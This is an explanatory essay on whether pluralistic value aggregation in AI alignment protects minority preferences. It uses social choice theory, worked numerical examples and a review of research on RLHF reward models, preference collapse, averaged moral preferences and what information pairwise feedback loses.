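# Whether pluralistic value aggregation can protect minority preferences in AI alignment

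## What it means to protect a minority when preferences are combined

Pluralistic value aggregation means combining the judgments of many people with different values into one standard for how an AI system should behave. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, ask people to judge the models' replies and then train the models on those judgments. People disagree about politics, religion, risk and manners, so someone has to decide what a model should learn from a divided group. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have long studied the same problem for elections and committees in social choice theory. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) urged AI developers to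 draw on that work and warned that improvised methods could marginalise large groups of the people a system affects.

People feared that a majority would use its numbers against everyone else long before AI. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison reported complaints that "an interested and over-bearing majority" was deciding public measures by superior force. He called any group a faction, whether a majority or a minority, if a shared passion or interest set it against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. A minority faction worried him less than a majority one because the rest can outvote it. He proposed a large and varied republic, where a majority with a common motive to oppress is less likely to form and finds it harder to act together. That remedy didn't change the voting rule, but a developer who combines people's judgments can also change the rule for combining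 them.

### From a divided population to one model

In a simple example, a hundred people rank three possible replies to a request for advice on a religious question. Reply a follows the teaching of the larger community, c follows that of the smaller one, and b gives advice that both can accept. Seventy people rank the replies a, b, c, and the other thirty rank them c, b, a. Everyone values their first choice at 10, their second choice (always b) at 8 and their last choice at 0, and approves of any reply they value at 5 or more.

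A preference profile is the full record of what each of these people prefers, with each person's answers kept together. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, writes it as a list of rankings, one per person; it can also hold ratings, as it does here. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one outcome, one ranking or one set of probabilities. There are many such rules, and they can give completely different results from the same profile. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options: 4 rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. Counting points for each place puts C on top. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first places puts A on top. Comparing the options two at a time, and discarding the narrowest majority when the results run in a circle, puts B on top.

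The usual way to train a model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to write text, collects several of its replies to the same prompt, and asks annotators which of two replies they prefer. From these choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores predicts the share of people who prefer one reply to the other:

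$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The resulting policy is the probability that the trained model gives to each possible reply to a prompt.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Most of the methods it surveys take only a pairwise table as input, which gives the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. In the example, the table shows that 70% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer a to c. It doesn't show whether the thirty people who prefer b to a are the same thirty who prefer c to b, or how strongly anyone feels. Real training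 data contains even less information, because annotators compare only a small sample of the possible replies.

The phrase "a single aggregated preference profile", used to describe what a population is reduced to, is therefore ambiguous. It may refer to the pairwise table, to one score per reply, or to one ranking of the replies. Scores keep less information than the table. Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two entries of the table above would predict that 84% prefer a to c, when the true figure is 70%, so no set of such scores can reproduce the table. A ranking keeps even less, because it drops the gaps between the scores. Whether "aggregation" can protect a minority depends a good deal on which of the three is meant.

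### Majority rule, the Borda rule and average value

The same hundred people get different replies under different rules.

| | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 70 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 30 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| First choices | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Borda points | 140 | 100 | 60 |
| Average value | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Approvals | 70 | 100 | 30 |

Majority rule picks a, which beats each of the other replies by seventy to thirty. That makes a the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each other option in a pairwise comparison. The Borda rule also picks a. It gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it, so here a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies exactly as the Borda rule does, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Average value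 picks b, because moving from a to b lowers the value for each of the seventy by 2, or 140 in all, and raises it for each of the thirty by 8, or 240 in all. The rankings show that seventy people prefer a to b, but not how slight their preference is.

If b is removed from the list, a has an average value of 7 and c has 3. Majority rule and the Borda rule also choose a, which the thirty value at 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two options and only votes to go on, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when people change their votes. To protect the thirty, a developer would have to give up one of those conditions, for instance by weighting some people more or by making one reply the default unless a large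 supermajority rejects it. The theorem does not cover a lottery over the two replies.

An aggregate can therefore protect a minority if it records how strongly people hold their preferences and if a compromise exists, but this protection is fragile. Reply b wins on average value only while its value to people exceeds ten times the majority's share of the population, so a smaller minority needs a better compromise. If the majority grows to 85 people, the average for a rises to 8.5 and b loses. If the majority stays at 70 but everyone values b at 6, b also loses, even though all hundred people would still approve of it.

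Average value also assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's, so the table's fifth row is meaningful only if utility can be compared between people. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, denied that such comparisons have any meaning. Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks outcomes by social welfare may be justified in using them.

People can also misreport their ratings. If the seventy rate b as a 6 instead of an 8, its average falls to 6.6 and a wins. Conitzer and colleagues describe this incentive and note that the median removes it, at least for a person who only wants the collective rating of a reply to be close to their own. But the median ignores the minority in this example, since the median ratings of 10 for a, 8 for b and 0 for c are simply those of the seventy.

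### Who counts as a minority

The thirty are a minority in the simple sense that they lost on one question, and there may be nothing wrong with that. The Rae–Taylor theorem in voting theory holds that if each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule gives every individual the highest expected utility. Under these conditions, people who lose one vote still win more often than not over the long run.

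The argument fails for a persistent minority, a group whose members are outvoted together on question after question. Suppose ten questions each split seventy to thirty. If a different random thirty percent lose each time, everybody can expect to get their way on about seven questions. If the same thirty percent always lose, they get their way on none, yet the ten tallies are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example. It distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny because the majority may be trying to treat the group well but have a different idea of what good treatment is. The philosopher Thomas Christiano concludes that a persistent minority is publicly treated as inferior, which weakens the vote's authority over its members. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* similarly argues that equal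 votes do not give equal power to people who are always outnumbered, so equality sometimes requires formally unequal institutions, such as federalism.

"Minority" can also mean a socially disadvantaged group of any size. Women are about half of most populations, and the poor can be a majority. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in perspective, and the groups underrepresented as a result need not be small. Small groups are also not always disadvantaged. Madison's list of "wicked" majority projects included abolishing debts and dividing property equally, so the minority he had in mind included creditors and landowners. Levitsky and Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* accepts that democracy must protect minority rights but argues that special protections for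 powerful minorities can distort political competition.

An aggregation rule that treats all people alike cannot distinguish thirty poor people from thirty rich people with the same preferences. Helping the poor people in particular requires either unequal weights or information beyond the preferences being combined.

Whether a view is a minority view also depends on which population one counts. A view can be rare among a model's users and common among the people who trained it, or the reverse. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, a very different mix from the company's user base.

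### Five kinds of protection

One way to protect a minority is to give it influence in proportion to its size. John Stuart Mill wanted this for parliaments. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he favoured Thomas Hare's scheme, which let any group of voters large enough to fill one seat elect a member, wherever in the country they lived. In an assembly of ten, thirty voters out of a hundred would hold three seats. They would still lose every vote by seven to three, and Mill accepted that the minority must give way within the assembly. A language model differs from a parliament because it answers similar questions many times, so a minority's share of influence can become a share of the answers.

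Mill objected to silencing the minority, asking, "Is it necessary that the minority should not even be heard?" A guarantee of being heard requires only that the group's view appear somewhere, whatever the decision. A model that recommends a and also sets out the case for c would satisfy it. The majority gives up very little under this guarantee, and the thirty may not gain much from it if everyone still acts on a.

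A floor limits how badly any group may fare. With a floor of 5 in the running example, only b passes, since a leaves the thirty at 0 and c leaves the seventy at 0. Without b, no option would meet a floor above zero. If each person sets their own threshold, the test requires only knowing which options each person approves. The max-min rule raises the floor as high as possible, which requires comparing how well off different groups are, so Arrow's objection applies again.

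A group with a veto can exclude outcomes without having to prove how strongly it objects to them. If the thirty can veto one reply, they will veto a, and the seventy will then choose b over c. But if b were not an option, vetoing a would leave only c, the thirty's favourite, even though everyone else opposes it.

A right that no vote can remove protects a single individual or a disadvantaged majority as readily as it protects the thirty. Many theories of democracy place bodily integrity and freedom of thought and expression beyond the reach of any majority. In Sen's formal treatment, which Mishra applies to AI, each person's preference alone decides between certain pairs of options, such as two colours for their own walls. Someone still has to decide which rights to include.

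In practice, providing one of these protections does not always provide the others. A guarantee of being heard does not stop a persistent minority from being outvoted. A disadvantaged group that makes up most of the population gains nothing from a rule designed to strengthen small groups, and may need a guaranteed minimum outcome or a right instead.

### Three forms of pluralism in language models

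Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve several value systems instead of averaging them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. None of them gives a group a veto or creates a right, although developers can impose restrictions.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable.) An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. This guarantees a minority a hearing, depending on where the threshold is set. One proposed method is to survey people, group their answers into clusters and then poll for a minimum level of support. A threshold of 20% would admit the thirty's reply c, but one of 40% would exclude it. If the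 threshold is very low, the model starts to give fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state the support for each answer, though they found that language models of the time did this badly.

Developers have since begun to train for this directly. Earlier work joined a main model to several community-specific ones and merged their outputs, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learns to cover multiple perspectives. Evidence about minorities in particular is lacking. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found four that tested Overton pluralism against a defined human population. All four tested against the population as a whole, and none checked whether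 the answers included a subgroup's views.

A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as a religion, a school of thought or a set of values. In the example, the seventy could ask for a and the thirty for c, and everyone would receive a reply worth 10 to them. This gives people who know to ask a very high floor. Steering works only where a reply matters mainly to the person who requested it, and only for viewpoints that the developer permits. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broad label can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype, in which case the thirty would get a reply based on someone else's idea of c.

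A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. If the population is the hundred people and each gives their first choice, the model would give answer a 70% of the time and answer c 30% of the time. This is a share of influence, and as is usual with proportional shares, a common opinion appears often even if it is harmful. The model can also match the overall proportions while misrepresenting the groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer a certain option. A model that swaps these two figures when it answers for each group still matches the combined figure of 50% exactly, but is off by 60 percentage points for both groups.

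## How training on pooled ratings favours the majority

Standard training favours the majority without anyone having to decide that it should. The developer fits one score per reply to everyone's comparisons, which averages the groups' preferences. Training the model to earn high scores then magnifies whatever lead the larger group had.

### Fitting one score to a divided group

The developer starts from a list of comparisons, in each of which an annotator preferred one reply, $y^+$, to another, $y^-$, and looks for the Bradley–Terry scores that make those choices as probable as possible. That amounts to making this loss as small as possible:

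$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

If annotators compare only replies a and b and choose a in a share $p$ of the comparisons, while the scores predict a share $q$, the average loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. Its slope in $q$ is $(1-p)/(1-q) - p/q$, which is zero only when $q = p$. So the best-fitting scores reproduce the observed share, regardless of what caused it.

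Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, point out that in a divided population this share is an average over groups. If group $u$ supplies a fraction $\eta(u)$ of the feedback and prefers a to b with probability $p_u$, then

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

For the hundred people in the running example, this is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the gap between the two scores settles at $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The weights are each group's share of the feedback, which may differ from its share of the public. A community whose members are half as likely to work as annotators therefore counts for about half as much.

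### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

With three or more replies, the scores can rarely match every share at once. What they do match is each reply's average. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for a reply $y$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random reply from the set that annotators compared. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, expressed as its rate of winning against a random rival. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a reply with a higher Borda score must also have a higher $r$. In the running example a wins 70% of its comparisons on average, b wins 50% and c wins 30%. The fitted scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. They predict that 64% of people prefer a to b and that 76% prefer a to c, when the true figure is 70% for both.

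Halpern and colleagues give this proof for an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each reply that can be set independently. A real reward model scores all replies with one set of parameters, and it can then score one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. They describe a proof that this can happen when the reward model is linear in fixed features of the replies.

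The Borda rule sometimes helps a minority, because it favours replies that many people find acceptable, even over one that a majority prefers. Suppose annotators also see a reply d, which the seventy rank last and the thirty rank just above a. Reply a still wins, with 210 Borda points to 200 for b. Now add e, a light rewording of d that everyone ranks just below it. The totals become 280 for a and 300 for b, so the compromise, b, wins, although everyone ranks the other replies in the same order as before and seventy people still prefer a to b.

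This protection is unreliable because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of near-copies in the sample can change the scores of unrelated replies. One proposed fix gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Many developers also record only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting a model, which discards the size of the split. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, reply a wins all four of its contests, and b loses again.

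### How optimisation sharpens a split

Up to this point a narrow majority still looks narrow, because it produces a small gap in scores. Next the developer trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy has a simple form:

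$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the original model gives two replies equal probability and a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first, the trained model gives them in the ratio $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$ to 1. The exponent does the damage:

| Penalty weight β | Majority reply, 51–49 split | Majority reply, 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% of answers | 70% of answers |
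| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | practically 100% |

As the penalty weight β falls to zero, the model ends up always giving the Borda winner, the reply with the highest score, whether it led by two percentage points or by forty. In the three-reply example with β at 0.1, the thirty would see their favourite, c, about once in 100,000 answers.

If the original model is neutral between two replies, training at β = 1 reproduces the population's split between them, so a single pooled reward can in principle preserve the minority's share of the answers. If the original model and the population both favour reply a by 70 to 30, the two ratios multiply and the trained model gives a 84% of the time. A high β also makes the model give more bad replies on questions where people mostly agree. If 95% of annotators prefer a sound reply to a faulty one, a model trained at β = 1 from a neutral start still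 gives the faulty reply one time in twenty.

Halpern and colleagues (June 2026) call this sharpening preference collapse, a term they credit to Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025). As optimisation gets stronger, the model's answers concentrate on a few that the reward favours. Their survey cites studies, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in which training amplified majority views or reduced the variety of replies. It also cites Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) and Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who keep a single reward but limit how strongly training optimises for it. Such limits can restore some of the minority's share of the answers, but the reward still ranks the answers in the same order.

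Sharpening is defensible if annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes. A 51–49 split is then weak evidence that the majority answer is right, and always giving that answer produces fewer errors than alternating. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reject this reasoning for moral questions in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their critique of Delphi, an early model that learned from crowdsourced moral judgments. When Francis Galton averaged people's guesses of an ox's weight in 1907, the average could be checked against the true weight. Moral disputes have no comparable answer to check against. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe and which a model could learn from averaged judgments.

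Taking the majority verdict can overrepresent the larger group's view even without any optimisation. Delphi's developers asked three crowd workers whether each model-generated judgment was plausible, and kept the majority's answer. In a population split 70–30, a majority vote among three random people returns the larger group's view 78% of the time.

### A lower bound on what a small group loses

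Chakraborty and colleagues tried to put a number on the harm. They compare the single-reward model with the model a group would get if the developer trained on that group's reward alone. The alignment gap is the difference between the two, measured by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Their theorem, as printed, is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\; \varepsilon\,\big(1 - \eta(u)\big)$$

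The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ depend on how the reward model represents replies and on how small the policy's probabilities can get. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how unusual group $u$ is. For a single pair of replies, the distance between two groups is the difference in their probabilities of preferring the first reply. $\varepsilon$ is how much further group $u$ is from some reference group than the next-furthest group is. With only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between them.

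The proof in the appendix gives a weaker bound than the printed one. Its second-to-last line shows that the gap is at least a constant times the square of the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own. An earlier lemma shows that this distance is at least $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$. Squaring this gives $\varepsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2/16D^2$, but the final line squares only the denominator. Since $\varepsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$ are at most 1, the corrected guarantee is smaller.

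Both versions of the bound grow as the group shrinks or becomes more distinctive. When a group falls from 50% of the feedback to 10%, the printed bound rises 1.8 times and the squared one 3.2 times. Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the printed bound and quadruples the squared one. Both bounds change little once a group is already small. Going from 5% to 1% raises the squared bound by less than a tenth.

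A bigger difficulty is that the benchmark for each group is a model tailored to that group, and when two groups want different things, no shared model can match both benchmarks. Suppose the seventy prefer a to c 90% of the time and the thirty prefer it 10% of the time, with β = 1 and an original model that treats the two replies equally. Each group's own best model would give a at that group's rate, while the shared model trained on pooled ratings gives it 66% of the time. For this objective, the gap between the shared model and a group's best model equals β times the KL divergence of the shared model from that best model, which is 0.91 for the thirty and 0.21 for the seventy.

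A model that split its answers evenly would leave each group with a gap of 0.51, and no single model can get the larger of the two gaps below that. So a little over half of the minority's loss comes from sharing a model at all, and the rest comes from weighting the groups by size. With β at 0.1, the minority's gap is 2.19 under pooling and 1.03 under an even split, so sharing a model accounts for slightly under half of the loss.

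The impossibility theorem is therefore a weaker case against pooled ratings than its name suggests. It shows that no single model can suit every group perfectly. That limit applies equally to the max-min training that Chakraborty and colleagues propose instead, which raises the reward of the worst-off group. Pooling is distinctive in how unevenly it spreads the loss. In the β = 1 case, the thirty lose more than four times as much as the seventy.

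### What happened when groups shared a reward model

The first experiment in the same paper avoids the benchmark problem because one text can satisfy both of its groups. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In 80% of the preference data, the preferred text was the one that a classifier rated more positive, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. Each group was indifferent to what the other cared about. The model trained on the combined reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Because a review can be both positive and short, no conflict of values forced this outcome, so the experiment is better evidence against pooling than the theorem is.

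A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. One group wanted answers a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field would understand. The table shows the share of each group's choices that a single reward model predicted correctly, for different mixes of the two groups in the training data. The last column is the average across the two groups, weighted by that mix.

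| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

From 2:1 onwards, the reward model was worse at predicting what the minority wanted than guessing, which would score 0.5. About three quarters of the fall had already happened at 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the users. Predictions for the majority improved little. The last column is perhaps the most worrying for developers, because they normally test a reward model on data with the same mix as the training data, and on that measure the 10:1 model looks slightly better than the 1:1 model.

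Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B on these rewards and on rewards from two similar pairs of groups, one divided over brief or thorough answers and the other over friendly or unfriendly ones. GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's answers to 50 prompts. At 10:1, the trained model won between 54% and 56% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% to 46% by the minority's, so all three minorities would have been better served by the original model. With only 50 prompts, chance could have had a large effect on the results, and in one dataset the minority did slightly worse at 2:1 than at 10:1. GPT-4 also both supplied the preferences and judged the answers. The experiments are good evidence about how training treats two clearly separated groups, but weaker evidence about real populations, where opinions overlap.

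### Averaging people's moral preferences

A developer can also learn each person's preferences separately and then average them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between two outcomes, each described by 23 features, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated a preference vector, which gives each feature a weight. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. The researchers then took the plain average of all the vectors, because a car would have only a split second to decide and could not run a million separate models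 in that time.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the average by comparing its decisions with those of the Borda rule applied to a large sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and in 95.1% of cases with ten. This agreement supports using the average as a shortcut, but it isn't evidence that the average protects minorities. With two outcomes the Borda rule is a majority vote, so any case in which the average sided with the minority counted as an error.

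Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority fares under this kind of averaging. They assume two groups, each with a single shared preference vector of length 1, and a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, two vectors rank a random pair differently with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Writing $\theta_A$ for the majority's vector, $\theta_D$ for the minority's and $\theta_C$ for the average, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

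$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C, \theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D, \theta_A)}, \qquad \theta_C \propto \alpha\,\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

A minority of 30% wins a smaller share of disputes as the angle between its vector and the majority's grows. At 90 degrees, the average vector has a component of 0.7 along the majority's direction and 0.3 along the minority's, so it lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. At 150 degrees, the two vectors partly cancel, so the average lies only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector and the minority wins about 13%. At 180 degrees, it wins none. Disputes also become more common as the angle grows, rising from half of all cases at 90 degrees to five sixths at 150.

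These shares fall short of 30%, but as long as everyone is honest, averaging gives the minority more than separate majority votes on each dilemma, which would give it nothing. The figures also assume that every vector has the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues did not rescale their vectors, and in their model a person who chooses more consistently has a longer vector and so more influence on the average. A minority could therefore win more than these figures suggest if its members choose consistently, or less if they do not.

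However, the majority gains by misreporting its preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can report one that brings the average back to its own true vector. If the two groups' true vectors are 90 degrees apart and the minority is 30%, the majority needs to tilt its report about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The minority can misreport too, but it can never turn the average more than about 25 degrees from the majority's report, so it can't pull the average past the majority's true vector.

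In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group gives one definite report and neither could do better by changing its own. The majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. For a minority of 30%, such an equilibrium exists whenever the true vectors are less than about 155 degrees apart, which covers both cases above. When they are further apart, no pair of reports is stable.

It is less clear how far this result applies to real systems. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not collude if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website are unlikely to know either, and they answer dilemmas instead of submitting vectors. The risk is more serious for consultations that publish running results or that organised campaigns can enter.

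Medians are a natural remedy because one extreme report barely moves them. Feffer and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately. In their two-group setting, nobody gains by lying and the outcome is stable. But the majority submits more than half of the vectors, so the median is always the majority's vector, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone tells the truth. They suggest that this might make the coordinate-wise median worse than averaging. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, also matches the majority's vector when there are only two uniform groups, and it doesn't prevent manipulation in general. Of the alternatives they discuss, only a lottery that adopts one random person's vector gives the minority its full 30% share.

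## What information protection needs and pooled ratings leave out

A lottery over people's views can give each group its exact share of influence only if whoever runs it knows each person's first choice. The simplest version is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. A developer who has kept only a pairwise table cannot run this lottery, because the table doesn't record anyone's first choice.

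### Three populations with the same table

Two other populations of a hundred people would produce exactly the same pairwise table as the running example.

| | Profile one (running example) | Profile two | Profile three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 70 a, b, c; 30 c, b, a | 40 a, b, c; 30 a, c, b; 30 b, c, a | 40 a, b, c; 30 b, a, c; 30 c, a, b |
| Prefer a to b | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Prefer b to c | 70 | 70 | 70 |
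| Prefer a to c | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First choices for a, b, c | 70, 0, 30 | 70, 30, 0 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Last choices for a, b, c | 30, 0, 70 | 30, 30, 40 | 0, 30, 70 |

Reply c is the favourite of 30 people in profile one and of nobody in profile two. A rule that uses only the pairwise table has to give both populations the same answers. If it gives reply c 30% of the time and reply a the rest of the time, the 30 people in profile one get their share. In profile two, the 30 people who like reply b best never get it, and 30% of the answers are a reply that is nobody's favourite. Collecting more ratings would not help, since it would only make the estimates of the same three percentages more precise.

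The same difficulty affects floors, such as a rule that no group should get its last choice. In profile one, a developer following this rule would choose b, which nobody ranks last. In profile three, the developer would choose a, and in profile two no reply satisfies the rule because each is some group's last choice. A developer who has only the table can therefore overlook a good compromise as easily as they can overlook a neglected group.

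Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a similar pair of profiles to prove that no method can compute random dictatorship from pairwise data. They also prove that, with M options, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

To see why, suppose every pairwise comparison among the M replies is tied. Whatever probabilities the model uses, at least one reply gets a probability of 1/M or less. Half the population might rank that reply first and the other half rank it last, and every comparison could still be a tie. The half that ranks it first deserves 1/2 of the answers but gets at most 1/M, which is 2/M of its share. With three replies the limit is two thirds, and with ten it is one fifth. This group is half the population, so the problem isn't confined to small groups. But a table of ties is the least informative possible, and most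 real tables contain more information.

### What the table reveals about a group's size

Anyone who likes c best must also prefer c to a. Only 30% of people prefer c to a, so at most 30% can like c best. Kim and colleagues apply this reasoning to every option. If $w_i$ is the share of people whose first choice is $y_i$, then

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

The share of people who like a reply best can be no larger than its lowest share against any single rival. In the running example, that limit is 70% for a, 30% for b and 30% for c. Since the three shares must add up to 100%, at least 40% of people must like a best. The three profiles above reach all these limits, so the table is consistent with c having anywhere from 0 to 30 supporters.

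A ceiling can rule out a large group but can't establish that a group exists. If 98% of people prefer a to c, at most 2% can like c best, so a claim that a tenth of the population does isn't credible. If the ceiling is 30%, the developer knows only that there may be a minority to protect. The ceilings equal the true shares when there are two options, and they tend to loosen as options are added. When Kim and colleagues tested 20 films, the ceilings averaged 19%, although the true shares of first choices must average 5%. Kim and colleagues still use these ceilings to divide a model's answers among groups, which is useful when a developer has no other record of who prefers what.

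If the developer still controls data collection, a better remedy is to keep each person's answers together. Suppose each annotator compares a with b and then b with c. In profile one, the thirty people who choose b over a all choose c over b as well, while in profiles two and three nobody makes both choices. Two linked answers per person are therefore enough to distinguish the running example from the other populations, and the only extra thing the developer has to store is an anonymous identifier.

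### When the same people keep losing

Linked answers matter even more across questions, because vote totals look the same whether the same people lose every time or the losers change at random. If the thirty losers in a group of one hundred are redrawn at random for each of ten votes, only about one person in twenty loses more than half of the votes, and a given person has about a six-in-a-million chance of losing all ten. Linking answers to just two questions would reveal a persistent minority of thirty, because 30% of people would lose both, compared with 9% if the losers changed at random.

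Even on a single question, a 70–30 vote may not mean that a minority exists. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates lasting disagreement between people from two other causes of a split vote. People may answer inconsistently, or they may have no preference and pick a reply only because the form requires one. The three populations below would all produce a 70–30 vote.

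| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose a, 30% always choose c | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses a 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 40% always choose a, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

Only the first population contains a minority that would lose if the model always gave *a*. In the second, everyone leans the same way, and in the third, nobody prefers *c*. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many votes a developer collects. Asking the same person twice measures how much of the disagreement lasts, and a "no preference" button shows how many people would otherwise guess. Neither is enough alone. The gap of 12 percentage points in the last row could also come from a population in which everyone has a preference but people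 differ mildly.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated annotators, whose repeated answers were independent. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would make a careless choice look like a firm conviction. Leaving a long gap before repeating the question would reduce this problem. A developer could also limit the expense by asking only some annotators twice.

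### How strongly people hold their preferences

Linked answers show who keeps losing but not how much they lose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal which reply has the highest average value.

One example has three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is 1.33 for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one. But if each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either rival, so training on pooled choices would favour it.

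Ignoring intensity hurts the compromise in the running example, reply b, but helps the compromise in the summaries example. That compromise arguably treats the groups more fairly than the summary with the highest average value, since a long or a short summary leaves two groups with nothing. Maximising average value requires information about intensity, but does not always protect people.

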